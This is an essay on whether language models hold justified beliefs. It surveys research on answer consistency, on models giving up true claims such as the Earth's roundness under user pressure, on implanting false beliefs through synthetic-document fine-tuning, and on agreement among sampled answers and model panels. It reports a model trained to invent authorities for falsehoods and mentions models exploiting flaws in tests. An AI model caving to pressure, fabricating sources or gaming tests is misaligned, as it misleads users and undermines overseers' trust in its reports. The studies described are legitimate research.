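Language models can have justified beliefs only if they have beliefs. Pretraining gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it rewards a model for predicting text whether or not the text is true. Philosophers disagree about whether later training changes this. Experiments can test how well a model's answers fit together and how the model responds when someone challenges one, but they can't settle that disagreement alone.

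### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

*Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists, argues that a model's correct answers alone don't show that it has beliefs. The simplest argument that they do is that a model that can name the capital of France knows that the capital is Paris, and anyone who knows something believes it. But people can learn which animals live nearby from tracks in the snow, though the snow doesn't know anything, and a model might carry information in the same way.

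Hofweber and colleagues also see a less familiar problem with saying that a pretrained model has beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but other mental states aren't like this. For example, someone can imagine that he is the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake. The standard for the model's internal states is how well they help it predict its training text. If a simplified and false picture of the world predicted the text better, a model that relied on that picture would be working as it should. On this argument, the model's states may represent the world, but they aren't beliefs, because they are meant to fit the data rather than to be true.

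Hofweber and colleagues go beyond this sceptical point because the models that most people use have had further training. When raters reward truthful answers, training favours internal states that help to produce such answers, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. Connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect, as might pretraining it on text selected for being true. Text that happens to be true would not be enough, because the argument concerns the purpose of the states.

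A sceptic can answer that raters reward what they believe, and their beliefs aren't always true. Hofweber and colleagues mention this reply but don't settle it. They note that philosophers have a similar worry about whether human senses reveal the world or only its appearance.

Other sceptics think it is always a mistake to attribute a mind to a language model. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies that these sceptics tend to assume what they set out to prove, and that attributing beliefs requires much less than attributing conscious experience. On interpretationism, one of the least demanding theories of belief, a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its actions well enough. If interpretationists are right, whether models have beliefs is largely a question for experiments.

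For *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that current language models do not know anything and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in both groups accepted that such models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The survey was small, and opinion may have changed since then because models have improved greatly.

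Some of the disagreement comes from how people define knowledge. Of the survey's five definitions, philosophers most often accepted the one that bases knowledge on intellectual virtue, which roughly means that the knower reaches the truth because they aim at it. Computer scientists were more willing than philosophers to count any true belief as knowledge.

Fierro and colleagues use Llama 3 8B's answers about platypuses to show that whether a model knows something can depend on how knowledge is defined. The model said that platypuses are mammals, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge must be consistent with the believer's other beliefs, but it does if knowledge is only justified true belief, because it correctly listed the features that platypuses share with other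 mammals. People who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean that nearly all of them don't, so the contradiction is milder than it looks. Anyone who tests a model for consistency has to make many such decisions about how literally to read its answers.

### Should a model's beliefs fit together?

Norms of rationality don't apply to a toaster, so it can't be irrational. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether coherence norms, which require beliefs to fit together, apply to language models. One such norm forbids contradictory beliefs, such as believing both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. People have a good reason to follow it, since their beliefs are supposed to represent a world without contradictions. But a pretrained model's task is to represent text, which contains plenty of them.

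One account holds that coherence norms bind models trained for truthfulness but not models that have only been pretrained. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a model that holds both has at least one that fails by its own standard. On this account, a model should be coherent only because it should be truthful.

Degrees of belief need more work, because a model's probabilities are for words and not for claims. Hofweber and colleagues convert one into the other by considering how the model would answer "Is it the case that p?", where p is the claim. They add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to agreement, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more", and call the total as(p). The total for replies that amount to disagreement is ds(p). The model's credence, or degree of belief, is then

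cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model would agree with probability 60%, disagree with probability 20% and otherwise avoid the question. Its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The formula excludes replies such as "I am quite sure", since whether a model's stated confidence matches its credence is a separate question. It also doesn't work for a model that lies, because it measures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers.

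The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 100%. Hofweber and colleagues explain why they should with an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A model with a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial scores 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if the claim is true, and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it is false. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, it would score 0.405 or 0.605, which is more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey the rules and are more accurate whatever the facts are.

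The argument supports coherentism less than a coherentist might hope, because a model that gives a true claim a credence of 1% and its denial 99% is perfectly coherent but almost completely wrong.

The cause of an inconsistent answer can also be unclear. Most models are pretrained on incoherent text and later trained for truthfulness, so a contradiction could be a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of the text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish the two by pretraining models from scratch on text with a controlled degree of incoherence. In their early results, a model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its training text, which suggests that some of the inconsistency in ordinary models comes from their training text.

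### How consistent are current models?

The simplest test is to reword a question. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites earlier research in which models answered simple factual questions fairly consistently when researchers reworded or translated them, and less consistently on controversial topics.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set a harder test, in which a model's decisions also have to fit its stated beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player secretly works against the others, and judged whether a given player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments.

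The researchers asked about each case in 16 ways. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision that depended on it. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 33%, asked whether to act if missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained two points if the event occurred and lost one if it did not. Anyone who maximises the expected score should make the same choice all three times.

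Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case, and that the probability P of taking an action depended on it by the rule

log(P/(1 − P)) = α + β log(z/(1 − z))

The constants α and β are fixed for each prompt, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. If the model had no stable belief about the case, the predictions would fail.

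For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also stayed accurate for types of decision or subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the rule. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

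An interpretationist could reasonably conclude that the best models have beliefs about cases like these. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have these beliefs. Their test is also narrower than BonJour's notion of coherence, because it measures whether a model treats one uncertain event the same way across many prompts, not whether its beliefs about different subjects support one another.

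More consistent models tend to be better, and in this study predictability rose broadly with a model's score on a general index of capability. But the index measures overall performance, not how often each model was right about these patients, players and experiments. Consistency is therefore a fair sign that a model is capable, but weak evidence that any particular answer is true.

### Building on earlier answers and giving way

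A model's input includes everything it has already written in a conversation, so its early statements can influence later ones. Smolin and Wilder measured this by having two models reason about a case five separate times without giving a probability, then asking for one several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model whose reasoning happened to lead it to suspect a player went on suspecting him. This is sensible if the reasoning is good, but a model will follow mistaken reasoning in the same way.

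Sokol and colleagues tested whether a user could get models to abandon five well-established claims, among them that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They put eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 through a fixed series of 20 challenges in one conversation. None offered evidence about the claim itself. Some appealed to friendship or trust, while others questioned whether a language model can know anything or used the model's earlier concessions against it. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if, in any run, it endorsed the false alternative or suspended judgement.

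Every model eventually gave in, and the October 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns. Several accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends have to trust each other. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described a world in which ships fade into haze instead of dropping below the horizon and the sun circles overhead like a lamp. Each of these details fit the false claim, so it made the conversation as a whole more coherent but less true.

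The newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were better at resisting appeals to friendship but were still vulnerable to philosophical arguments. They would first concede that their confidence only reflects patterns in their training data, then that they can't validate their own reasoning, and finally that they should not insist on the claim. No model gave the obvious response, which is to admit that it cannot answer the sceptic but still believe that the Earth is round. Alston's distinction between being justified and being able to show it would have allowed this. Sokol and colleagues found that the models kept a claim only as long as they had a rebuttal.

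These results are easy to overstate. The study counted a model as giving way if it did so in at least one of five runs, so it does not measure how often models give way. The headline result also combines suspending judgement with endorsing a falsehood, which is a worse failure. The researchers did not test people in the same conversation. Developers have also been working on the problem. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, which was released after the models in the study, describes training data meant to stop the model from giving in when users push back. But a model trained never to give way will also defend its errors, unless it can tell a good objection from mere persistence.

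### The reason given and the reason used

In epistemology, the basing relation is the connection between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. A detective may have excellent evidence against a suspect but believe he is guilty because of an old grudge. The evidence gives her a justification, but her belief isn't based on it, so most epistemologists would say she doesn't know he is guilty, even if he is. Foundationalists and coherentists both need this relation, because someone can have good support for a belief without holding it because of that support.

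A language model can always give a reason for its answer when asked, but it is usually hard to tell whether that reason had anything to do with the answer. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) avoided this problem by supplying the real cause themselves. They placed a false statement in a marked part of the prompt and asked questions that depended on it. The original model, Qwen3 8B, often answered as if the statement were true, but it nearly always mentioned where the statement came from. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of other false statements, each document following a prompt that contained its statement. They wanted the model to treat whatever appeared in the marked part of the prompt as something it already knew.

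On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the statement without naming the prompt as its source rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 statements, and to 86% after 10,000. None of the test statements appeared in training. In one published example, the model made up an authority to support the falsehood and dismissed the truth as outdated, although the prompt was the reason for its belief. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained the model to do this, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary models invent sources. They do show that a model can confidently appeal to an authority that played no part in producing its answer. Training a model to cite retrieved documents makes such appeals easier to check, though a real document it cites may also have played no part in the answer.

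Camilo Chacón Sartori argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that language models generally lack proper basing relations. The evidence comes from two tasks in which a model proposed a change, explained why it should work, and then saw the result. In the first, it tried to make programs run faster by adjusting the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanation matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, it predicted that a change would speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which are delays in fetching data from memory. The program did run slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%.

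The second task was to adjust the settings used to train a neural network, where the pattern reversed. The model's explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. It once correctly identified why training had become unstable and chose a standard remedy, but the network's error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference comes from what the model can observe. Measurements show little about what happens inside a processor, so the model relies on rules of thumb from its training text, which often work for reasons it misidentifies. When a neural network trains badly, the measurements show the cause fairly clearly, but knowing the cause does not determine how to fix it. A human expert such as a master craftsman may know exactly where to strike the chisel without being able to explain why, whereas the model always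 has an explanation.

The study covers only two tasks, which differ in other ways, and Chacón Sartori estimates that the percentages are uncertain by 10 to 15 points. The argument about basing also has a gap, because people often act on false theories and succeed by luck, and their actions are still based on those theories. The compiler result shows that the explanation was often wrong about why the change worked, but not that the model would have chosen the same change without the explanation.

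A direct test would be to alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Smolin and Wilder came close to this by comparing answers that followed different pieces of reasoning. Their result suggests that written reasoning influences a model's conclusions. But they studied reasoning written before the answer. When a user challenges a claim, the model writes its reasons afterwards, so those reasons can't have produced the claim.

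### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also study how a model holds a belief by giving it one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each falsehood, they prepared a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

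One of the falsehoods was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested how far it had spread by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The fine-tuned models usually answered such questions as if the falsehood were true, but did so less reliably when it contradicted basic science. A false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The spread depended on the variety of the fine-tuning documents. A model fine-tuned on paraphrases of a single description repeated the falsehood just as well but applied it much less to related questions.

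The implanted beliefs also survived criticism. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, but this made little difference. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against each falsehood for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their beliefs and often argued back, citing details from the invented documents. Models that had only read the falsehood in a prompt often abandoned it. Longer reasoning did not help either. Qwen3 32B sometimes recalled that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F, and it rarely reversed a conclusion reached early in its reasoning.

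The models faced different kinds of challenge, which may explain why one defended an invented baking temperature while others gave up the roundness of the Earth. Claude argued about the facts, and the implanted documents had given the models plenty of details to argue back with. Sokol and colleagues questioned whether the models could know anything at all, over as many as 20 turns, and nobody has reported trying that on an implanted belief.

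Falsehoods are easier to implant in a model when they fit what it already believes. Slocum and colleagues fairly easily implanted invented events and plausible technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but found the mistake when the researchers asked it to look for one in a text that stated the same law. Across the 24 falsehoods, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. A coherentist would expect something like this, since a new belief that conflicts with many others has less support, but the same mechanism would also make a model resist a surprising truth.

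The documents' agreement with one another mattered more than who appeared to have written them. The researchers planted the falsehood more effectively when they revised the documents to be more consistent and to state it more directly. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real, respected ones made no difference, and neither did removing them. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that models learn more from a reliable source. In their experiment, though, the source was reliable because it agreed with other training data, and the famous names on the synthetic documents had no such record.

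An implanted falsehood can spread without becoming exactly like the model's other beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, and these classifiers labeled most of the implanted falsehoods true. Other classifiers, trained to detect implanted falsehoods, caught all but the most plausible. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, since the classifiers may have detected peculiarities of synthetic text, which contains more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

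Implanting one belief in a model can disturb others, and in one comparison the method that implanted a belief more firmly did more damage to the model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including an invented river and an invented mineral, were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single falsehood became worse at telling the real from the invented. The model they trained to accept statements in its prompt kept most of this ability, but it abandoned a falsehood more readily when a user said that authoritative sources contradicted it.

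Two other studies found limits to how far fine-tuning reaches. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their political views less on questions that were more distant in meaning from the training data, though the training still affected their performance on a separate test of gender bias. A model that learns to exploit flaws in its tests may start to misbehave in unrelated ways, and in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) researchers tried to prevent this with an implanted belief. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents in which exploiting such flaws was acceptable because it helped developers find and fix them. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, although a model that had fully absorbed this idea would have had no reason to treat cheating on a test as part of a wider pattern of bad behaviour.

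## When does agreement make claims more likely to be true?

Under some conditions, agreement among claims is good evidence that they are true, though claims that support one another can still be false. Probability theory makes those conditions precise. The same calculations apply to two witnesses at a trial, fifty answers from one language model, or a panel of nine different models.

### Unreliable witnesses who agree

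In the best-known example, from C. I. Lewis's 1946 book and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. One report alone may do little to confirm the story, but together the reports make it very probable. Witnesses who were lying or mistaken could have told many different stories, so they would be unlikely to all tell the same one.

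A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that a question has n equally likely answers, only one of which is correct. Each witness gives the correct answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of the n − 1 wrong answers at random, without influencing the other witness. Two witnesses are both right with probability r². They both give one particular wrong answer with probability ((1 − r)/(n − 1))², and there are n − 1 wrong answers, so they agree on some wrong answer with probability (1 − r)²/(n − 1). If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

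r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/(n − 1))

Suppose there are ten suspects and each witness identifies the culprit 40% of the time. Two witnesses both name the culprit 16% of the time and both name the same innocent person 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 80% of the time. If a third witness agrees, the figure rises to 96%.

These witnesses are wrong more often than they are right, but each report is still good evidence. A witness is six times as likely to name a given suspect if he is guilty (40%) as if he is innocent (about 6.7%), so each report naming him multiplies the odds of his guilt by six. Three such reports raise the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, then 4:1, then 24:1. If the witnesses identified the culprit only 10% of the time, they would be doing no better than guessing, and the probability of the suspect's guilt would stay at 10% however many of them agreed.

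Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers, as Lewis emphasised. With a thousand suspects, a witness who is right 10% of the time does far better than chance, and when two such witnesses agree, they are right more than 92% of the time.

The result depends on the witnesses being independent. If the second witness copies the first one's answer half the time, the two agree on the culprit 28% of the time and on an innocent person 32% of the time. Their shared answer then has only a 47% chance of being right, slightly better than the 40% chance for the first witness alone.

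Witnesses who have never met can also mislead if they tend towards the same wrong answer. Suppose one of the ten suspects has a bad reputation. Each witness has a 50% chance of naming him if he is innocent, but only a 40% chance if he is guilty, because he would then threaten them. The chance that he did it is 10% before anyone testifies and about 7% after two witnesses have named him, and each further witness who names him lowers it again.

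### Condorcet's jury

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a related result about majority votes in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that one voter being right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, and leaving aside ties, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. A majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. In the second case, adding voters makes the majority even less likely to be right.

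The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that voters who never communicate are often still not independent, because the same causes can affect all of them. Jurors who hear the same convincing liar will tend to make the same mistake, even if they vote in secret.

One way to restore independence is to consider only trials in which the jurors face the same circumstances, since their remaining differences may be unrelated. But if those circumstances include a convincing liar, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger jury will do worse than a smaller one. For most real decisions, independence and competence are each plausible under some description of the case, but almost never both under the same description.

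### Can agreement create credibility?

Lewis thought that agreement supports a story only if each report has at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour replied in 1985 that, in the witness example, enough agreement among independent witnesses makes it reasonable to believe them even if none of them had any credibility beforehand.

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, sided with Lewis, and gave a general proof of a point that Michael Huemer had first argued in 1997. Let A be the story, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two witnesses' reports of it. The proof makes two assumptions:

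- **Independence.** Given that A is true, the first report makes the second neither more nor less likely, and the same holds given that A is false.
- **No individual credibility.** P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A), so neither report alone changes the probability of A.

If a report doesn't change the probability of A, the witness must be just as likely to make it whether A is true or false, so the report multiplies the odds of A by one. Because the reports are independent, their effects multiply, and two such reports still leave the odds unchanged. P(A | E₁, E₂) therefore equals P(A), and the agreement gives no support to A. But if each report supports A slightly, two independent reports support it more than either does alone. On these assumptions, agreement can only strengthen support that the individual reports already provide.

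Huemer later concluded, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, that the argument doesn't refute coherentism, because coherentists can rely on a weaker kind of independence. They need only assume that, once the first witness has reported A, the second is more likely to report it if A is true than if it is false. This change alone has the odd consequence that, if single reports are worthless but two together support A, then A also becomes more probable when neither witness reports it. Huemer avoids this by also redefining what it means for a witness to lack credibility. On the new definition, the probability of A doesn't change if one witness reports it and the other does not.

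These revised conditions are consistent. Suppose that A is as likely to be true as false, and that the witnesses behave as follows:

| | Both report A | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A is true | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| If A is false | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

If one witness reports A and the other doesn't support the report, the probability of A stays at 50%, while two reports raise it to 67%. But someone who has heard the first witness and doesn't yet know what the second will say should already put the probability of A at 60%. Under Huemer's conditions, the first report always raises the probability in this way, so his witnesses do have some credibility in Lewis and Olsson's sense. Huemer doesn't find coherentism plausible, and claims only that probability theory alone doesn't refute it.

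Other philosophers have tried to defend BonJour. William Roche reads him as claiming only that a single report leaves the story as likely to be false as true. Such a report can still be strong evidence, since with ten suspects it could raise the probability that one of them is guilty from 10% to 50%. On this reading, BonJour and Lewis hardly disagree. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, showed that the proof does not apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details, perhaps a song that was playing during the robbery. Ted Poston argues that the result comes from the probabilistic framework and does not affect theories such as Thagard's, which treat coherence as a matter of explanation.

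This dispute matters less for language models than for coherentism, because models usually do much better than chance on the questions people ask them. The independence of their answers is more doubtful.

### Are more coherent claims more likely to be true?

The witnesses so far have all told the same story, but most coherent systems contain different claims that support one another. Philosophers have proposed several ways to measure how well such claims fit together. David Glass and Olsson suggested measuring their overlap, which for two claims is P(A and B)/P(A or B). Tomoji Shogenji suggested P(A and B)/(P(A) × P(B)), which is how many times more likely the claims are to be true together than if they were unrelated. If two witnesses name the same one of ten suspects, the overlap between their claims is 1, the maximum, and Shogenji's measure is 10. With only two suspects, the overlap is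 still 1 but Shogenji's measure falls to 2. Philosophers have not agreed on which measure is best.

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a set of claims can become more coherent while becoming less likely to be true as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of their case. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both could be true. Rick's claim makes the set more coherent, but the three claims can't be more likely to be true together than the first two are.

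Luc Bovens and Olsson pointed out in 2002 that this compares the wrong probabilities, because it ignores that Rick made his report. Suppose Tweety is equally likely to be any of 100 animals: 48 birds that fly, one ostrich, one penguin and 50 flightless animals that aren't birds. Jane and Carl are each right 80% of the time. Rick says "penguin" for 80% of penguins and 5% of other animals. Before anyone speaks, there is a 2% chance that the first two claims are both true and a 1% chance that all three are. After Jane and Carl speak, the chance that both their claims are true is about 8%. After Rick speaks too, the chance that all three claims are true is 39%.

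That left open whether more coherence makes claims more probable when everything else is equal and the reports count as evidence. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees this, and Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005. Both theorems assume that the reports are independent given the facts, that each has some credibility, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims themselves. They differ in other ways:

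| | Bovens and Hartmann | Olsson |
|---|---|---|
| Case used in the proof | Two sets of three claims | Two witnesses who make the same claim |
| Reliability of the witnesses | A fixed level | Uncertain, and revised as reports come in |
| What stays equal in the comparison | The witnesses' reliability and the initial probability that all the claims are true | Only the initial probability that a witness is reliable |
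| Further condition | None | The measure must be able to give different scores to different cases of full agreement |

Invented numbers can illustrate the first theorem. In one set of three claims, there is a 10% chance that all are true, a 20% chance that exactly one is false and a 70% chance that all are false. In another, there is a 10% chance that all are true and a 90% chance that exactly two are false. The first set is more coherent by both measures, because its claims are usually either all true or all false. For each set, three witnesses report one claim each. If each witness is twice as likely to make a report when it is true as when it is false, the chance that all three claims are true is 35% for the first set and 31% for the second. If each is ten times as likely, the figures are 83% and 92%. The second set does better with reliable witnesses because at least two of them must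 be wrong for any of its claims to be false, while one mistake is enough in the first set. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability.

A criminal case with two witnesses illustrates Olsson's theorem. Suppose each witness is either reliable and names the culprit, or unreliable and names a suspect at random. If each has a 20% chance of being reliable, two who agree are right 58% of the time when there are ten suspects and 69% of the time when there are two. If the chance is 50%, the figures are 93% and 90%. With ten suspects, witnesses are less likely to agree by chance, but each suspect was also less likely to be guilty to begin with. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. A coherence measure that gives agreement a higher score when there are ten suspects is therefore wrong in the 20% case,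 and one that gives it a lower score is wrong in the 50% case. The overlap measure is an exception to the theorem only because it gives agreement the same score for ten suspects as for two.

Huemer rejects several of the assumptions, including the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the claims. Two witnesses who each assert A seem to support it in a way that one witness who asserts it twice does not, although the content is the same. He also thinks a fair comparison should hold fixed the probability of each separate claim. In the three-claim example, that probability is 23% in the first set and 40% in the second, so the comparison would be unfair. With Huemer's condition added, the proof no longer works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this strategy can go too far, because if a coherentist holds enough things fixed, coherence will lead to truth by definition.

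Other philosophers accept the theorems but look for a different connection between coherence and truth. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed that, in a standard case, more coherence on some measures makes it more probable that the witnesses are reliable. When each witness has a 20% chance of being reliable, agreement raises that chance to 41% with ten suspects, but only to 23% with two. Agreement is better evidence of reliability with ten suspects, even though the witnesses' answer is less likely to be right than with two. Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence has this link to reliability in every case. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, more coherent sets were usually more probable, so coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb.

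### Asking one model many times

A common way to get better answers from a language model is to sample many answers to the same question, with some randomness in each, and take the answer that appears most often. Researchers call this self-consistency. They also use the share of samples that agree as a measure of confidence, and some developers reward agreement in training.

Samples from one model resemble jurors who have all heard the same evidence. For any single question, the samples are independent, because each depends only on the model, the prompt and chance. Taking more samples therefore identifies the model's most probable answer more precisely, but doesn't make that answer correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If its errors are scattered over many wrong answers, the most common answer among fifty samples will almost certainly be right. If it gives one particular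 wrong answer 50% of the time, the most common answer will probably be wrong, and taking more samples will make that more likely.

Sampling is therefore good at exposing random errors, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, because a model's guesses usually differ when it has no information about the answer. Sampling misses systematic errors, which the model repeats because it has learned a misconception or makes the same faulty inference every time. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls the two kinds "flickering" and "ghost" hallucinations, and found ghost hallucinations harder to detect, both by comparing samples and by following how a single answer develops. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that repeated errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get larger. Four representative detection methods all performed poorly on these errors,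 though using a second model helped.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement predicts correctness in 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students in a graduate computer science course had collected the answers, sampling 50 for each question. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

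Agreement predicted correctness in all twelve comparisons, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. In each pair of comparisons, the correlation was higher on the mathematics questions. Lewis's reasoning would predict this, because models that guess are less likely to agree by chance when there are a thousand possible answers. However, the two tests also differ in other ways.

The largest model's answers were the most consistent, but their agreement was the least informative. In 77% of its results on the science questions, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the mid-sized model, which was about as accurate, the corresponding error rate was between 36% and 43% without step-by-step reasoning and 28% with it. Changing the prompt often didn't help. The students wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the science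 questions the largest model was confidently wrong for every student who tried it. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the error rates are weak evidence about newer models, but a smaller exploratory test found similar overconfidence in Claude Opus 4.7.

### Asking several models

A second model can catch a systematic error in the first if it doesn't share that error. How often two models share errors depends on how often they are wrong about the same questions and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

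Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the second of these using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors matched slightly more often between models from the same company. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even when those models had different developers and designs. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Models may also agree because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

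The pattern also appears in newer models and specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right less often (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

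Developers also use panels of models to judge the work of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

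k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even its unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

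A natural remedy is to choose models from different developers, but this seems to achieve little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did find lower correlations between model families, but hardly any fewer shared errors. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

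p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that accept 10% and 5% of false claims would both accept 0.5% of those claims if their errors were independent, but about 2.5% if their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.3. A more varied pair can still share more errors if its models are less accurate, because the overlap expected under independence depends only on the models' accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the more accurate model was wrong, the second model disagreed with it only about 40% of the time.

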